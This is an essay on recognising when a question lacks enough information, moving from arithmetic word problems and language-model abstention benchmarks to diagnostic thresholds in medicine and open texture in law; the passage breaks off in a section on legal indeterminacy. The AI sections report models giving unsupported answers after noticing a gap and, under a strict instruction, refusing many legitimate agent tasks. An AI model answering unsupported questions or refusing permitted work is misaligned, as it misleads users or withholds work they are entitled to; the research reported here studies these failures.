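# Recognising Insufficient Information: From Missing Premises in Arithmetic to Underdetermined Questions in Medicine and Law

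## What it means for a question to lack information

A question lacks information when the available facts do not determine its answer. The clearest cases are in school arithmetic, where removing a number from a word problem usually makes it unsolvable, and a careful reader can prove this. Cases in medicine and law are messier. Doctors and judges seldom have every fact and often have to decide anyway. How much information is enough depends on the decision, on how much harm a mistake would do and, in court, on rules about who loses when doubt remains.

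Psychologists have argued for a century over whether a skill learned in one subject carries over to a distant one. Researchers now ask the same about language models, the programs behind chatbots, which people consult about sums, symptoms and contracts. A student or model that learns to notice a missing number in an arithmetic problem may or may not get better at noticing a missing blood test in a medical case.

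### A phone call without a price

A payphone charges 20 cents a minute once a call has passed its sixteenth minute. What does a 36-minute call cost? The last 20 minutes come to 20 × $0.20 = $4.00. The first 16 cost 16 times the opening rate, which the problem leaves out. With r for the opening rate in dollars, the price is

16r + $4.00

and that is as far as anyone can get. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, built a training experiment around this problem and gave it a complete twin, in which the opening rate is 25 cents and the call costs exactly $8.00.

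Now suppose the caller knows that opening rates in town run from 20 to 50 cents. The price then lies between $7.20 and $12.00, though the caller still cannot work out the exact amount. A caller with $15 in coins has enough whatever r is. If the caller has only $10, we cannot tell, because $10 covers the call only if r is at most 37.5 cents. Even without that range, we know $7 is not enough, because Li and Gu's wording has the rate "drop" to 20 cents, so it must have started higher.

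So the same facts can be sufficient for one question and insufficient for another. The test is to work out the answer for every value the missing facts could take, given what is known. If the answer is always the same, the information is sufficient for that question. The price, 16r + $4.00, fails the test because it changes with r. "Is $15 enough?" passes because the answer is yes for any r up to 68.75 cents.

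*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a missing-premise problem roughly as follows: a set of premises supports exactly one answer to a question, and removing one premise leaves either several possible answers or none. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also includes both cases in its definition of an under-specified question.

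Questions also differ in how much information they lack. *QuestBench* (2025) collects problems that one more value would settle. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) generalises this to k, the smallest number of missing values that would settle the problem whatever they turned out to be. Fewer than k values can be enough, depending on what they are. For example, if a half-price offer is open only to members who call on a Sunday, two facts are missing when we don't know whether the caller is a member or what day it is. If the caller turns out not to be a member, we don't need to know the day.

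### Enough for what?

The payphone test is all or nothing, but for many real questions sufficiency is a matter of degree. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog has a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. Suppose the owner knows only that the dog weighs between 19 and 21 kilograms, so the dose is somewhere from 95 to 105 milligrams. This information is insufficient by the strict test because the answer still varies. Whether it is good enough to dose the dog depends on what harm a 5-milligram error does, which arithmetic can't settle. In this graded sufficiency, the required degree depends on the stakes, the alternatives and the rules of the setting. Medicine's thresholds for treatment and the law's burdens of proof are two ways of fixing it.

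Even judging whether a text answers a question requires a standard for how certain the answer must be. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, and calls a text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. In its example, a text that says Ali lives in Paris is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, because the country is then almost certainly France. This standard is weaker than the one in the payphone example, since someone from Paris, Texas could take the same train on holiday.

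People and models disagree about where to draw this line. In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) had a model judge repeatedly whether a passage was sufficient to determine how much the band Metallica earned from its 2004 tour. According to the passage, the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. In one run the model answered "insufficient" because the figure covers all the band's earnings, and in another it answered "sufficient". The answer key counts the passage as sufficient, though the stricter reading is hard to fault. Jain and Garimella conclude that sufficiency runs along a spectrum from literal matching to reasonable inference, and they make the strictness of their own method adjustable. A "wrong" verdict on a case like this may reflect a different standard rather than a failure to notice something.

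### Four kinds of unanswerable question

Researchers often file quite different troubles under "unanswerable". They call for different remedies.

- **Missing facts.** The dog's weight and the payphone's opening rate belong here. Supply the fact and the question has an answer.
- **Ambiguous wording.** All the facts may be present while the words fit more than one request. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, include an instruction to "finalize" something, which could mean saving it or sending it. Only the person who wrote the instruction can clear that up.
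- **False premises.** *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) lists a search query for the Harry Potter film that came out in 2008. There was none. More detail about 2008 will not help, and the useful reply corrects the mistake.
- **Questions nobody can answer.** *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) includes disputes without a scientific consensus, such as the origin of the universe, and speculation about the next 50 years. No further detail from the person asking would settle them.

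These categories overlap. The 2023 list has a separate category for mathematical problems with too many unknowns, but these are also missing-fact problems. Kirichenko and colleagues use six categories, adding questions whose answers have gone out of date and questions of personal opinion, and they say that their categories overlap. Some legal cases also fall across categories, with facts and rules that narrow down the answer without settling it.

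Mixing different kinds of flawed question makes a single score hard to interpret. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) tests models on a mathematics collection whose makers introduced flaws into the problems in five ways: they deleted key facts, made them vague, imposed unrealistic conditions, brought in unrelated objects or removed the question. A model could score higher on that collection by learning to spot absurdities, without getting better at noticing a missing number.

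### What to say when the facts run out

There are several ways to respond to the payphone problem besides naming a price, and language models tend towards whichever response their training rewarded. Developers first train a model to predict text from a vast collection of documents, then train it on examples of good replies and on people's preferences between replies. For reasoning models, which write out long working before a final answer, they add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In answer-only training, every problem has a solution and only the correct final answer earns a reward, so replying "there is not enough information" never does.

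*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a different reward for problems with a missing premise. The table shows how it applies to the payphone example.

| Response | Payphone example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "What is the rate for the first 16 minutes?" | 1.0 |
| Answer conditionally | "16r + $4.00, where r is the opening rate" | 0.6 |
| Abstain | "The problem does not give enough information" | 0.3 |
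| State an assumption | "Assuming 25 cents, $8.00" | −0.3 |
| Answer outright | "$8.00" | −1.0 |
| Defer | Wait until someone has read the rate card | no category |

The ranking is a debatable choice. A caller in a hurry might prefer the openly stated assumption to a bare refusal. The scheme was built for word problems, so it has no place for deferral, which means postponing the decision or passing it to a person. In a clinic, deferral is often sensible.

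Researchers also disagree about what counts as abstention, meaning a refusal to give a definite answer because the information does not support one. Li and Gu's grading instructions for arithmetic problems classify a formula with variables as an unsupported answer, so "16r + $4.00" fails under their rules, whereas Tong and colleagues give it a score of 0.6. Kirichenko and colleagues accept any reply that avoids a direct answer, including one that expresses uncertainty or answers only part of the question. Liu and colleagues require an explicit refusal or a request for clarification, so an agent that silently stops fails. In all of these studies, another language model does most of the grading. Kirichenko and colleagues' grader agreed with human labels on 88% of a checked sample. Abstention rates from different studies cannot be compared without checking the grading rules.

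### Two errors and a moving threshold

The two possible errors are a premature answer, which is a definite answer to a question that the information does not settle, and a needless abstention, which withholds an answer that the information supports. A test made up only of unanswerable questions detects only premature answers, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would get full marks.

Researchers guard against this by pairing problems. Fan and colleagues kept the original versions of many of the problems they made unanswerable. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks for agents, which are language models that can act through software, such as by sending email or cancelling a booking. In each pair, one task is fine to carry out, and the other is nearly identical but contains one reason not to act. An agent scores only if it gets both right, so one that always acts or always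 refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random cannot beat 25%.

Pairs make it possible to separate two quantities that a plain abstention rate blends. Discrimination is the ability to tell sufficient cases from insufficient ones. Willingness to abstain is how readily someone abstains overall, rightly or wrongly. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how observers pick out faint signals, has a measure for each. Let H be the share of insufficient cases on which someone abstains, F the share of sufficient cases on which they abstain, and z the function that turns a share into its position on a standard bell curve. Then

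d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A larger d′ means the model better distinguishes insufficient from sufficient questions, and a lower c means it abstains more readily. The invented figures below show a model's performance on 100 insufficient and 100 sufficient questions, before training and after two kinds of training. A decision is right if the model abstains on an insufficient question or attempts a sufficient one.

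| | Abstains when it should | Abstains when it should not | Right decisions out of 200 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67 | 20 | 147 | 1.28 | 0.20 |
| More willing to abstain | 80 | 33 | 147 | 1.28 | −0.20 |
| Better at telling cases apart | 80 | 20 | 160 | 1.68 | 0.00 |

On a test with only insufficient questions, both kinds of training raise the score from 67 to 80, even though one of them adds a needless abstention for each of the 13 premature answers it removes.

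This also happens outside invented tables. Liu and colleagues added a strict instruction to check every request and refuse when in doubt. Claude Opus 4.7 then held back on 93% of the tasks where it should have, up from 79%, and on 41% of the tasks that were in order, up from 19%. Its discrimination (d′) barely changed, from 1.73 to 1.77, and the share of pairs it got entirely right fell from 59% to 51%. The instruction did improve discrimination in two models that had acted too readily, with Gemini 3 Flash rising from 1.49 to 1.90. But Liu and colleagues wrote it knowing the traps in their test, so part of that gain probably came from telling the models what to look for.

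Models with similar accuracy can also have opposite faults. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two small models on deciding when to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, whether or not it was needed.

### Three skills that may travel separately

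To handle missing information well, people and models must at least notice that something is missing, act on it, and know how much information the field requires. They can do one of these without being able to do the others.

The difference between noticing that a question can't be answered and declining to answer it is easiest to see in reasoning models, because researchers can read their working. Li and Gu gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 404 unanswerable questions from mathematics, history and science. In 316 cases, the model's written reasoning identified a gap or flaw that ruled out a unique answer, but in 135 of those (43%) it still gave an unsupported answer. Gu and colleagues call this the detection-to-abstention gap. Liu and colleagues found something similar in tasks where the reason to stop appears only partway through. In 74% of the failures, that reason had already appeared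 in the agent's search results. This is weaker evidence that the agent noticed the problem, since text in a search result may have no effect on what the agent does.

A reader can sometimes notice that information is missing from a question's wording alone. The payphone problem, as Li and Gu use it, opens by referring to "that price" when no price has been mentioned, so a reader can spot the gap before doing any arithmetic. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of their test questions by cutting everything before the final question, which can leave similar references to things never mentioned. Learning to notice such references is useful, but it may not help with a hospital record that lacks a test result, because the record's wording may give no sign of the gap.

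Transfer is improvement in one kind of task caused by learning another. It is near when the tasks are similar, as with two word problems that each lack a number, and far when they differ greatly, as with a word problem and a patient's file. "Far" is imprecise, however, because tasks can differ along several dimensions. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) identifies nine, including the field of knowledge, the physical setting and the time since learning, and argues against summing up far transfer in a single number.

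Willingness and discrimination can also change separately. Dong and colleagues trained four models on questions about physical situations, such as whether to run a humidifier in a very dry room. In one experiment, they trained each model to imitate a copy of itself whose internal activity they had nudged towards "yes". The models became readier to act, both on the physical questions and on six unrelated tests, but their discrimination did not change significantly. When the researchers instead trained the models on correct answers, discrimination rose sharply on new physical questions, but the gain did not carry over to the unrelated tests. This is one study of fairly small models and it did not cover medicine or law, but it shows that a change in behaviour can spread across subjects without a change in the underlying judgment.

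Knowing the field's standard seems the hardest of the three to learn from arithmetic, because the standard for word problems is always a unique answer. Practice on payphone problems could plausibly teach a person or a model to look for gaps and point them out, but those problems don't cover how sure a doctor must be before starting treatment, or which party should lose when the evidence is evenly balanced.

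## When doctors have enough information to act

A doctor can know enough to treat a patient without knowing exactly what is wrong. When someone has a viral cold, the doctor can treat the symptoms without finding out which strain caused it, because the answer would not change the treatment. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine* (Bhise, Rajan and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to argue that doctors need to bring their doubt below some threshold before treating, but need not remove it. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (National Academies, 2015) takes the same view, and describes diagnosis as a cycle in which clinicians gather information, interpret it and judge whether they have enough. They may start treatment before they are certain, and then use the patient's response as further evidence.

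Since 1975 medicine has had a formula for working out how much doubt is acceptable, though few doctors apply it with pen and paper.

### Doubt in the doctor, gaps in the record

Bhise and colleagues reviewed 123 articles on diagnostic uncertainty and found that none of them defined it. They propose defining it as a clinician's subjective perception of being unable to explain the patient's problem accurately. Uncertainty in this sense depends on what the doctor perceives, whereas the payphone problem lacks an opening rate whether or not anyone notices. Diagnostic uncertainty can therefore be absent in an overconfident doctor who has half the necessary facts and present in an anxious doctor who has a complete record. The definition suits research into why doctors order tests, since the feeling of doubt is a large part of the reason, but we can't use it to judge whether a doctor had enough information.

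Researchers have measured how uncertain doctors feel in ways that may not agree with each other. Some asked doctors how likely a breathless patient was to have heart failure, and counted any answer from 21% to 79% as uncertain. Others searched medical records for words such as "maybe", or took more than three consultations as a sign of doubt. A doctor who puts the chance of heart failure at 60% counts as uncertain under the first method, but may still have ample reason to treat.

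Other writers have sorted medical uncertainty by its causes. As Bhise and colleagues recount, Fox distinguished the limits of a doctor's own learning from the limits of medical knowledge. Beresford distinguished a shortage of data, the difficulty of applying findings about populations to a single patient, and doubts that arise from relationships between patients and staff. Han's 2011 taxonomy lists probability, ambiguity and complexity as sources. For example, a drug may work for seven patients in ten without anyone knowing which seven (probability), the trials behind that figure may conflict (ambiguity), and the patient may have other illnesses that interact with the drug (complexity). *Navigating the uncertainty*, a paper on vaccine hesitancy, describes a later revision by Pomare and colleagues, who added uncertainty about health systems and ethics and argued that the types overlap.

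Someone can supply the result of a blood test that nobody ordered, just as someone can supply the payphone's opening rate, but much of what these taxonomies list can't be supplied this way. *Manifestations and implications of uncertainty for improving healthcare systems* separates risk, where we can list the outcomes and give each a probability, from uncertainty, where we can't. More information generally helps with risk. It often reduces uncertainty too, but never eliminates it.

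### How sure is sure enough?

In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer published a method for deciding when to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extended it to decisions about testing. An invented disease shows how the method works. Left untreated, the disease causes a serious complication in 20 of every 100 people who have it. A drug reduces that to 10, but it causes an equally serious complication in 1 of every 100 people who take it, whether or not they have the disease.

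Giving the drug to 100 sick people prevents 10 complications and causes 1, a net benefit of 9. Giving it to 100 healthy people just causes 1. Call the net benefit of treating the sick B and the net harm of treating the healthy H, so that B = 9 and H = 1. If p is the probability that a patient has the disease, treatment does more good than harm when

pB > (1 − p)H

and the break-even point is

p = H / (H + B) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%

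The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 10%. At 15%, for example, 85 of every 100 patients treated are healthy and get no benefit from the drug, but the group still has fewer complications than it would without treatment.

How probable a disease must be before doctors treat it depends on the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two contrasting examples: doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lesion in the lung.

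The threshold also depends on what the patient cares about. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. Suppose a patient minds the drug's complication three times as much as the disease's. Then H rises to 3 and B falls to 10 − 3 = 7, so the threshold is 30%. A doctor can therefore need different amounts of evidence to justify treating two patients with identical records and the same chance of disease.

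The formula does not fit every treatment decision. Someone who has had a blood clot may take a drug to prevent another, but doctors would diagnose a recurrence only once a new clot appeared. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the clot would then count twice, once as the disease and once as the harm the disease does. They instead treat the predisposition as certain and ask how likely another clot is. If the drug halves that risk and seriously harms 1 patient in 100, and that harm is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the risk of another clot exceeds 0.01 / 0.5 = 2%.

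### When another test is worth doing

Return to the invented disease and its 10% threshold, and suppose the doctor can order a test. It comes back positive for 90% of people with the disease and negative for 90% of people without it. For a patient whose chance of disease is 30%, the probability after each result is

positive: 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 79%

negative: 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63) = 4.5%

One result would put the probability of disease above the threshold and the other would put it below, so the doctor needs the test. For a patient who starts at 60%, a positive result gives 93% and a negative result 14%. Both are above the 10% threshold, so the doctor should treat the patient whatever the test shows, even though the diagnosis is still uncertain.

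Following the test would do harm here, even though it is fairly accurate. Suppose 100 patients each have a 60% chance of disease, and the doctor withholds the drug from those who test negative. This spares 36 healthy people a needless treatment, a benefit of 36 × 1 = 36, but 6 sick people also go without the drug, a harm of 6 × 9 = 54. The net loss is 18. If the patients each have a 30% chance instead, the same policy spares 63 healthy people and misses only 3 sick ones, for a net gain of 63 − 27 = 36.

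Pauker and Kassirer express this as two limits on the probability of disease. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* sets out how both limits follow from the treatment threshold and the accuracy of the test. In the example, a positive result can raise a patient's probability of disease to 10% only if it starts at 1.2% or higher, and a negative result can lower it to 10% only if it starts at 50% or lower. If the test itself does harm, the range narrows. It runs from 3.4% to 40% when that harm is 0.18, on a scale where the harm of treating a healthy person is 1.

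The table applies the same test, now assumed harmless, to three patients under three treatment thresholds.

| Chance of disease before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Treat above 3% | Treat above 10% | Treat above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.1% | Test first | Do not treat | Do not treat |
| 30% | 79% | 4.5% | Treat | Test first | Test first |
| 60% | 93% | 14% | Treat | Treat | Test first |

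Each row shows one record, and whether that record is sufficient depends on the threshold. The patient at 60% needs no test if the threshold is 10%, but she needs one if she minds the drug's complication three times as much as the disease's.

A doctor whose patient is at 60% is like the payphone caller with $15, who has enough whatever the missing number is. But the fact that matters most is whether the patient has the disease, and if the doctor could learn that for certain, healthy patients would not get the drug. So the record is sufficient only relative to the available tests, and a better test could make it insufficient again.

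Many tests give a number, which can carry more information than a plain positive or negative. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that the usual derivation of the two limits treats every test as a yes-or-no answer with fixed accuracy, which biases the model towards too little testing. Suppose some patients with a 60% chance of disease get an exceptionally low reading that is 20 times as common in healthy people as in sick ones. Their chance of disease falls to 7%, which is below the threshold, so the test was worth doing after all.

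### Doctors do respond to the stakes

In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) tested whether doctors act as the formula prescribes. They gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, three versions of a case of suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The probability of a clot was 50% in every version. Only the benefits and harms of treatment changed, so any difference in the participants' decisions came from those. In the base case, 40 of the 41 would treat. All 41 would treat when the balance of benefits and harms was more favourable, and only 16 would when it was less favourable.

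The instructions had told participants that treatment is justified above a calculated probability, which may have prompted them to think in thresholds. Even so, 25 of them withheld treatment in the least favourable version, where the formula still supported it. A model that combined the calculation with how much the doctors expected to regret each kind of mistake fitted their choices better, but the comparison between models is tentative because it is based on 41 people.

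### Stopping too soon and testing too much

Premature closure, the clinical version of a premature answer, means settling on a first diagnosis and no longer considering reasonable alternatives. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber and colleagues (2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors by internists (specialists in adult medicine). Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. Mistakes in thinking contributed to 74% of the cases and faults in the organisation of care to 65%. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

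Every case in that collection was a known error, so the study can't show how often doctors stop early and turn out to be right. The investigators also knew that the first diagnosis was wrong, and hindsight makes a neglected alternative look more obvious than it was.

If doctors knew when their diagnoses were unreliable, they could investigate further. An experiment covered in Bhise and colleagues' review suggests that they often don't know. The 118 American internists who took part diagnosed four written cases in stages, from the patient's history to definitive test results, and rated their confidence at each stage. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and only 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence was similar, at 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones. The more confident they were, the fewer extra tests they requested. The experiment used only four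 written cases, so doctors may behave differently in a clinic.

More information can make this worse. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes an older experiment in which Oskamp gave clinicians one patient's case in instalments. Their confidence rose substantially with each instalment, but their accuracy improved only modestly. The clinicians seem to have based their confidence on how much they had read, which is a poor guide to whether they had enough information to answer the question.

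Doctors can also err the other way and keep testing when they already have enough information. Bhise and colleagues link diagnostic uncertainty to excessive testing, more referrals and hospital admissions, and unnecessary surgery. They add that nobody had measured how much extra health care it causes, and that guidelines meant to discourage needless tests had not yet reduced testing rates. Such guidelines can be hard to apply because they are written for clear cases. For example, the American College of Physicians advises against scans for ordinary low-back pain without warning signs, but Bhise and colleagues think a scan may be prudent if a patient reports fever and weight loss and the clinic measures neither.

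They also suggest that doctors who admit their uncertainty will follow patients more closely, and that their patients will be more likely to return if they don't improve. This is plausible, but the effect on patients is less clear. Han (2013), in *Conceptual, methodological, and ethical problems in communicating uncertainty in clinical evidence*, leaves open whether this candour strengthens or weakens patients' autonomy, and whether it does more good than harm. Doctors' training may also matter. According to *The Tenerife moment in health professions' education*, treating uncertainty as a weakness encourages false certainty and silence among staff.

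### Estimates that start too high

To use a threshold, a doctor needs a reasonable idea of how likely the disease is. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues asked 553 American primary care practitioners to estimate the probability of disease in four ordinary cases, before a test and after each possible result. The table gives their median estimates, followed in brackets by the range that the research evidence supports.

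| Condition and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

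Much of the error was in practitioners' estimates before any test. With the urine culture, they adjusted their estimates by about the right factor but had started far too high. With the mammogram, they overreacted to a positive result, and a negative one did not change their median estimate at all.

They also did badly when Morgan and colleagues supplied every number. In this question, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. The practitioners had to estimate how likely someone with a positive result was to have the disease. Of 1,000 people, 1 is a true positive and about 50 are false positives, so the answer is about 2%. The median reply was 95%. Practice at spotting gaps would not prevent this error, because the practitioners drew the wrong conclusion from sufficient information.

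Just over half of the practitioners were still in residency, the supervised training that follows medical school, but more experienced doctors made similar errors. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, put similar cases to 414 family physicians in Istanbul who had been in practice for 17 years on average. The physicians overestimated the probability of disease in all six scenarios, and their median answer to the 1-in-1,000 question was also 95%.

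Overestimates do harm only if they put the patient on the wrong side of the threshold. In the pneumonia case, 72.5% of the practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' study would give antibiotics even after a clear X-ray. That could be right, since the real probability of pneumonia was still 10% to 19% and antibiotics often make sense at moderate probabilities. But nearly all the practitioners would also treat after a positive X-ray, so for about seven in ten the X-ray could not change whether they prescribed antibiotics. Treatment is harder to defend in the urinary case. The patient had no pain or difficulty passing urine, and 71% would treat him after a positive culture, when his chance of an infection was at most 8.3%.

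### Deciding without the numbers

One fair objection is that clinicians seldom have the probabilities the formula needs. Morgan and colleagues concede that the relevant figures are hard to find for many conditions, and one of their participants said that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine". According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, there is no agreed way to determine the threshold either, and it shifts with how ill the patient is and how each doctor and patient weighs the risks. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that nobody can know in advance how much a treatment will help or harm an individual, so doctors have to estimate both from trials on groups.

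A rough estimate of the chance of disease is often enough. In the invented example, a doctor who can only narrow it to between 55% and 80% should treat without testing, because every value in that range is above 50%. If the doctor can only narrow it to between 5% and 70%, though, the doctor can't use the formula to decide whether to test.

Defenders also point out that doctors weigh harms and benefits whether or not they write down numbers. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tries to infer their thresholds from this intuitive weighing. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* uses the idea of a threshold, without numbers, to explain why general practitioners refer some patients and not others.

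These replies show that a threshold is still a useful way to think about a decision, but a doctor who uses one can still decide wrongly. If the threshold for treatment is 10%, a doctor who puts the chance of a urinary infection at 80% when the evidence supports 8% at most will treat wrongly, however carefully he or she has weighed the harms. Better probability estimates would help more. Morgan and colleagues note that practitioners' estimates before testing were most accurate for heart disease, one of the few conditions with good probability calculators, even though nobody could consult one during the survey. But after a positive exercise test, the same practitioners put the chance of heart disease at 70%, when the evidence supports 11% at most.

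### How far the payphone comparison goes

Some gaps in clinical information closely resemble a missing premise in an arithmetic problem. A doctor may need a kidney test before choosing a dose, or may be unable to calculate a risk score because one item is missing. In such cases, it is clear what information is missing, and someone can obtain it.

But leaving a word problem unanswered does no harm, and its missing number stays missing until someone provides it. A sick patient may get worse or better while the doctor waits, and either change is informative. Waiting is therefore both a way to gather evidence and a risk. The standard of proof differs too. Anyone who can do the arithmetic will agree that 16r + $4.00 has no single value, but two competent doctors who agree on every fact about a patient can disagree about whether those facts are enough, because they weigh the harms differently.

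Premature closure resembles the payphone problem even less. A careful reader can spot the gap in that problem from its wording, but a medical record can look complete and fit the first diagnosis well while also fitting another that would call for different treatment. The doctor has to think of the other diagnosis to find the gap. Graber and colleagues found that inadequate knowledge was uncommon, which suggests that many of the doctors could have thought of another diagnosis but had stopped looking. A general habit of asking what else could be true might help them, if such a habit carries over from one subject to another. Word problems with a deleted number give little practice in this habit, because the reader only has to notice what is missing, not think of a rival explanation.

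## When facts or legal rules leave a case undecided

Courts, like doctors, often have to decide before the facts are known. Even when the facts are complete, the legal rule that should settle the case may be unclear, and more evidence cannot resolve that.

The usual example is a rule banning vehicles from a public park, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made up in 1958. Suppose neighbours say that a car crossed the grass at night, but nobody can show that it did. This is a gap in the facts, like the payphone's missing rate. A camera recording could fill it, and the rule would then settle the case. Now suppose everyone saw a child drive an electric toy car along the path, but they disagree about whether a toy car is a vehicle. This is a gap in the law, and a recording wouldn't help because everyone already agrees on what happened.

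A gap in the law doesn't always affect the outcome of a case. The payphone test also works on unclear rules, if we vary the meaning of the rule instead of a missing number. If the park exempts children under ten from all its rules and the driver is six, she may drive her toy car whether or not it counts as a vehicle. Without such an exemption, the outcome depends on what "vehicle" means, and someone has to decide whether it includes toy cars.

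### Why better drafting can't close every gap

Hart used a rule banning vehicles from a park to argue that rules have a core of clear applications and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. An ordinary car is in the core, and roller skates and toy cars are in the penumbra. Hart probably took the example from a real case. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, traces it to *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether an aeroplane was a vehicle under a law against moving stolen vehicles between states.

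Hart's chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), uses the term open texture for the way rules leave some cases undecided. This happens partly because it is unclear whether general words cover certain cases. Hart gives two reasons why a longer and more careful rule would not solve the problem. The people who write rules can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and their own aims are therefore incomplete. A council that bans cars has chosen quiet over the convenience of drivers, but if it never thought of toy cars, it has not chosen between quiet and the pleasure of children who play in them. The council's intentions then contain no answer for a judge to discover, so somebody else has to make the choice.

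This argument would hold even if English were perfectly precise. The council could redefine a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, which would settle the case of the toy car. That definition would also ban electric wheelchairs, probably unintentionally. Hart objects that such drafting settles future questions "in the dark".

Hart thought that judges in the penumbra should not simply do as they liked, but should ask whether the toy car is close enough to the clear cases in the ways that matter, given what the rule is for. He also did not think that most law was uncertain. Legislatures sometimes leave a rule open on purpose, as with the duty to take reasonable care, because nobody can list in advance what every situation demands. Stopping to look for traffic is almost no burden to a driver, unless the passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. The drawback of an open standard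 is that people may learn only afterwards, from a court, what it required of them.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller challenged the supposedly clear core. He imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller doubted that the rule covered it, and he argued that nobody can apply a rule without understanding its purpose. His example shows that a clearly worded rule can still leave a case undecided. It is weaker evidence that this happens often, since a driver who parks on the grass is an easy case. Fuller could reply that we find that case easy only because we already know the rule's purpose.

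Experiments suggest that people use both a rule's text and its purpose to judge whether someone has broken it. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, found that the text had more influence. Moral purposes affected judgments in conditions that favoured a spontaneous response, while people kept more closely to the text in conditions that favoured analysis. So two people can disagree about whether the memorial truck raises a problem at all, and the same person might answer differently after thinking longer. The experiments can't establish which answer is legally correct.

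### Could there still be a right answer?

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected the idea that judges must use their own discretion when no rule decides a case. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) he argued that the law also contains principles, which count for or against a result without dictating it as rules do. His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889. A young man had poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. The statute on wills had no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, partly on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong.

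If law consists only of rules, the judges in that case invented an exception and applied it to the grandson after the event. Dworkin thought instead that the principle was already part of the law and that the grandson never had a right to the money. *Law's Empire* (1986) extends this into a method in which the judge looks for the interpretation that both fits the community's past legal decisions and justifies them best. In the toy-car case, the judge might ask which view of public parks makes most sense of the council's other rules on noise, safety and play.

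Dworkin's view explains why lawyers in hard cases argue about what the law already is, rather than just asking the judge for a favour. It also answers a worry about fairness, since on Hart's account a party may lose because of a choice the judge made only after that party had acted. But lawyers could argue as if there were a right answer even if there were none. Two capable judges might also agree on every past decision, disagree about which interpretation best justifies them, and share no further standard that would settle the matter. Dworkin replied that disagreement doesn't prove there is no answer. That is true of many subjects, including history, where scholars disagree about whether an event happened even though it either did or didn't.

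If Dworkin is right, the toy car is more like the night-time car than it first seemed, because an answer exists and people merely don't know it. The question is still open. In *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, Capps (2025) tentatively concludes that vagueness, silence and contradiction never leave a case without a legal answer, though he reports a broad consensus among legal scholars that the law does run out. An answer that nobody can verify is still little help to parents who want to know whether to let their child drive in the park.

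### The claim that lawyers can justify anything

Members of critical legal studies, a movement that developed in American law schools in the 1970s, went much further than Hart. Yablon, in *The Indeterminacy of the Law*, describes them as rejecting the idea that legal doctrine can ever compel a particular result. The boldest version of the claim is that existing law lets a judge justify any result in any case. Solum (1987) set out this version in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* to refute it.

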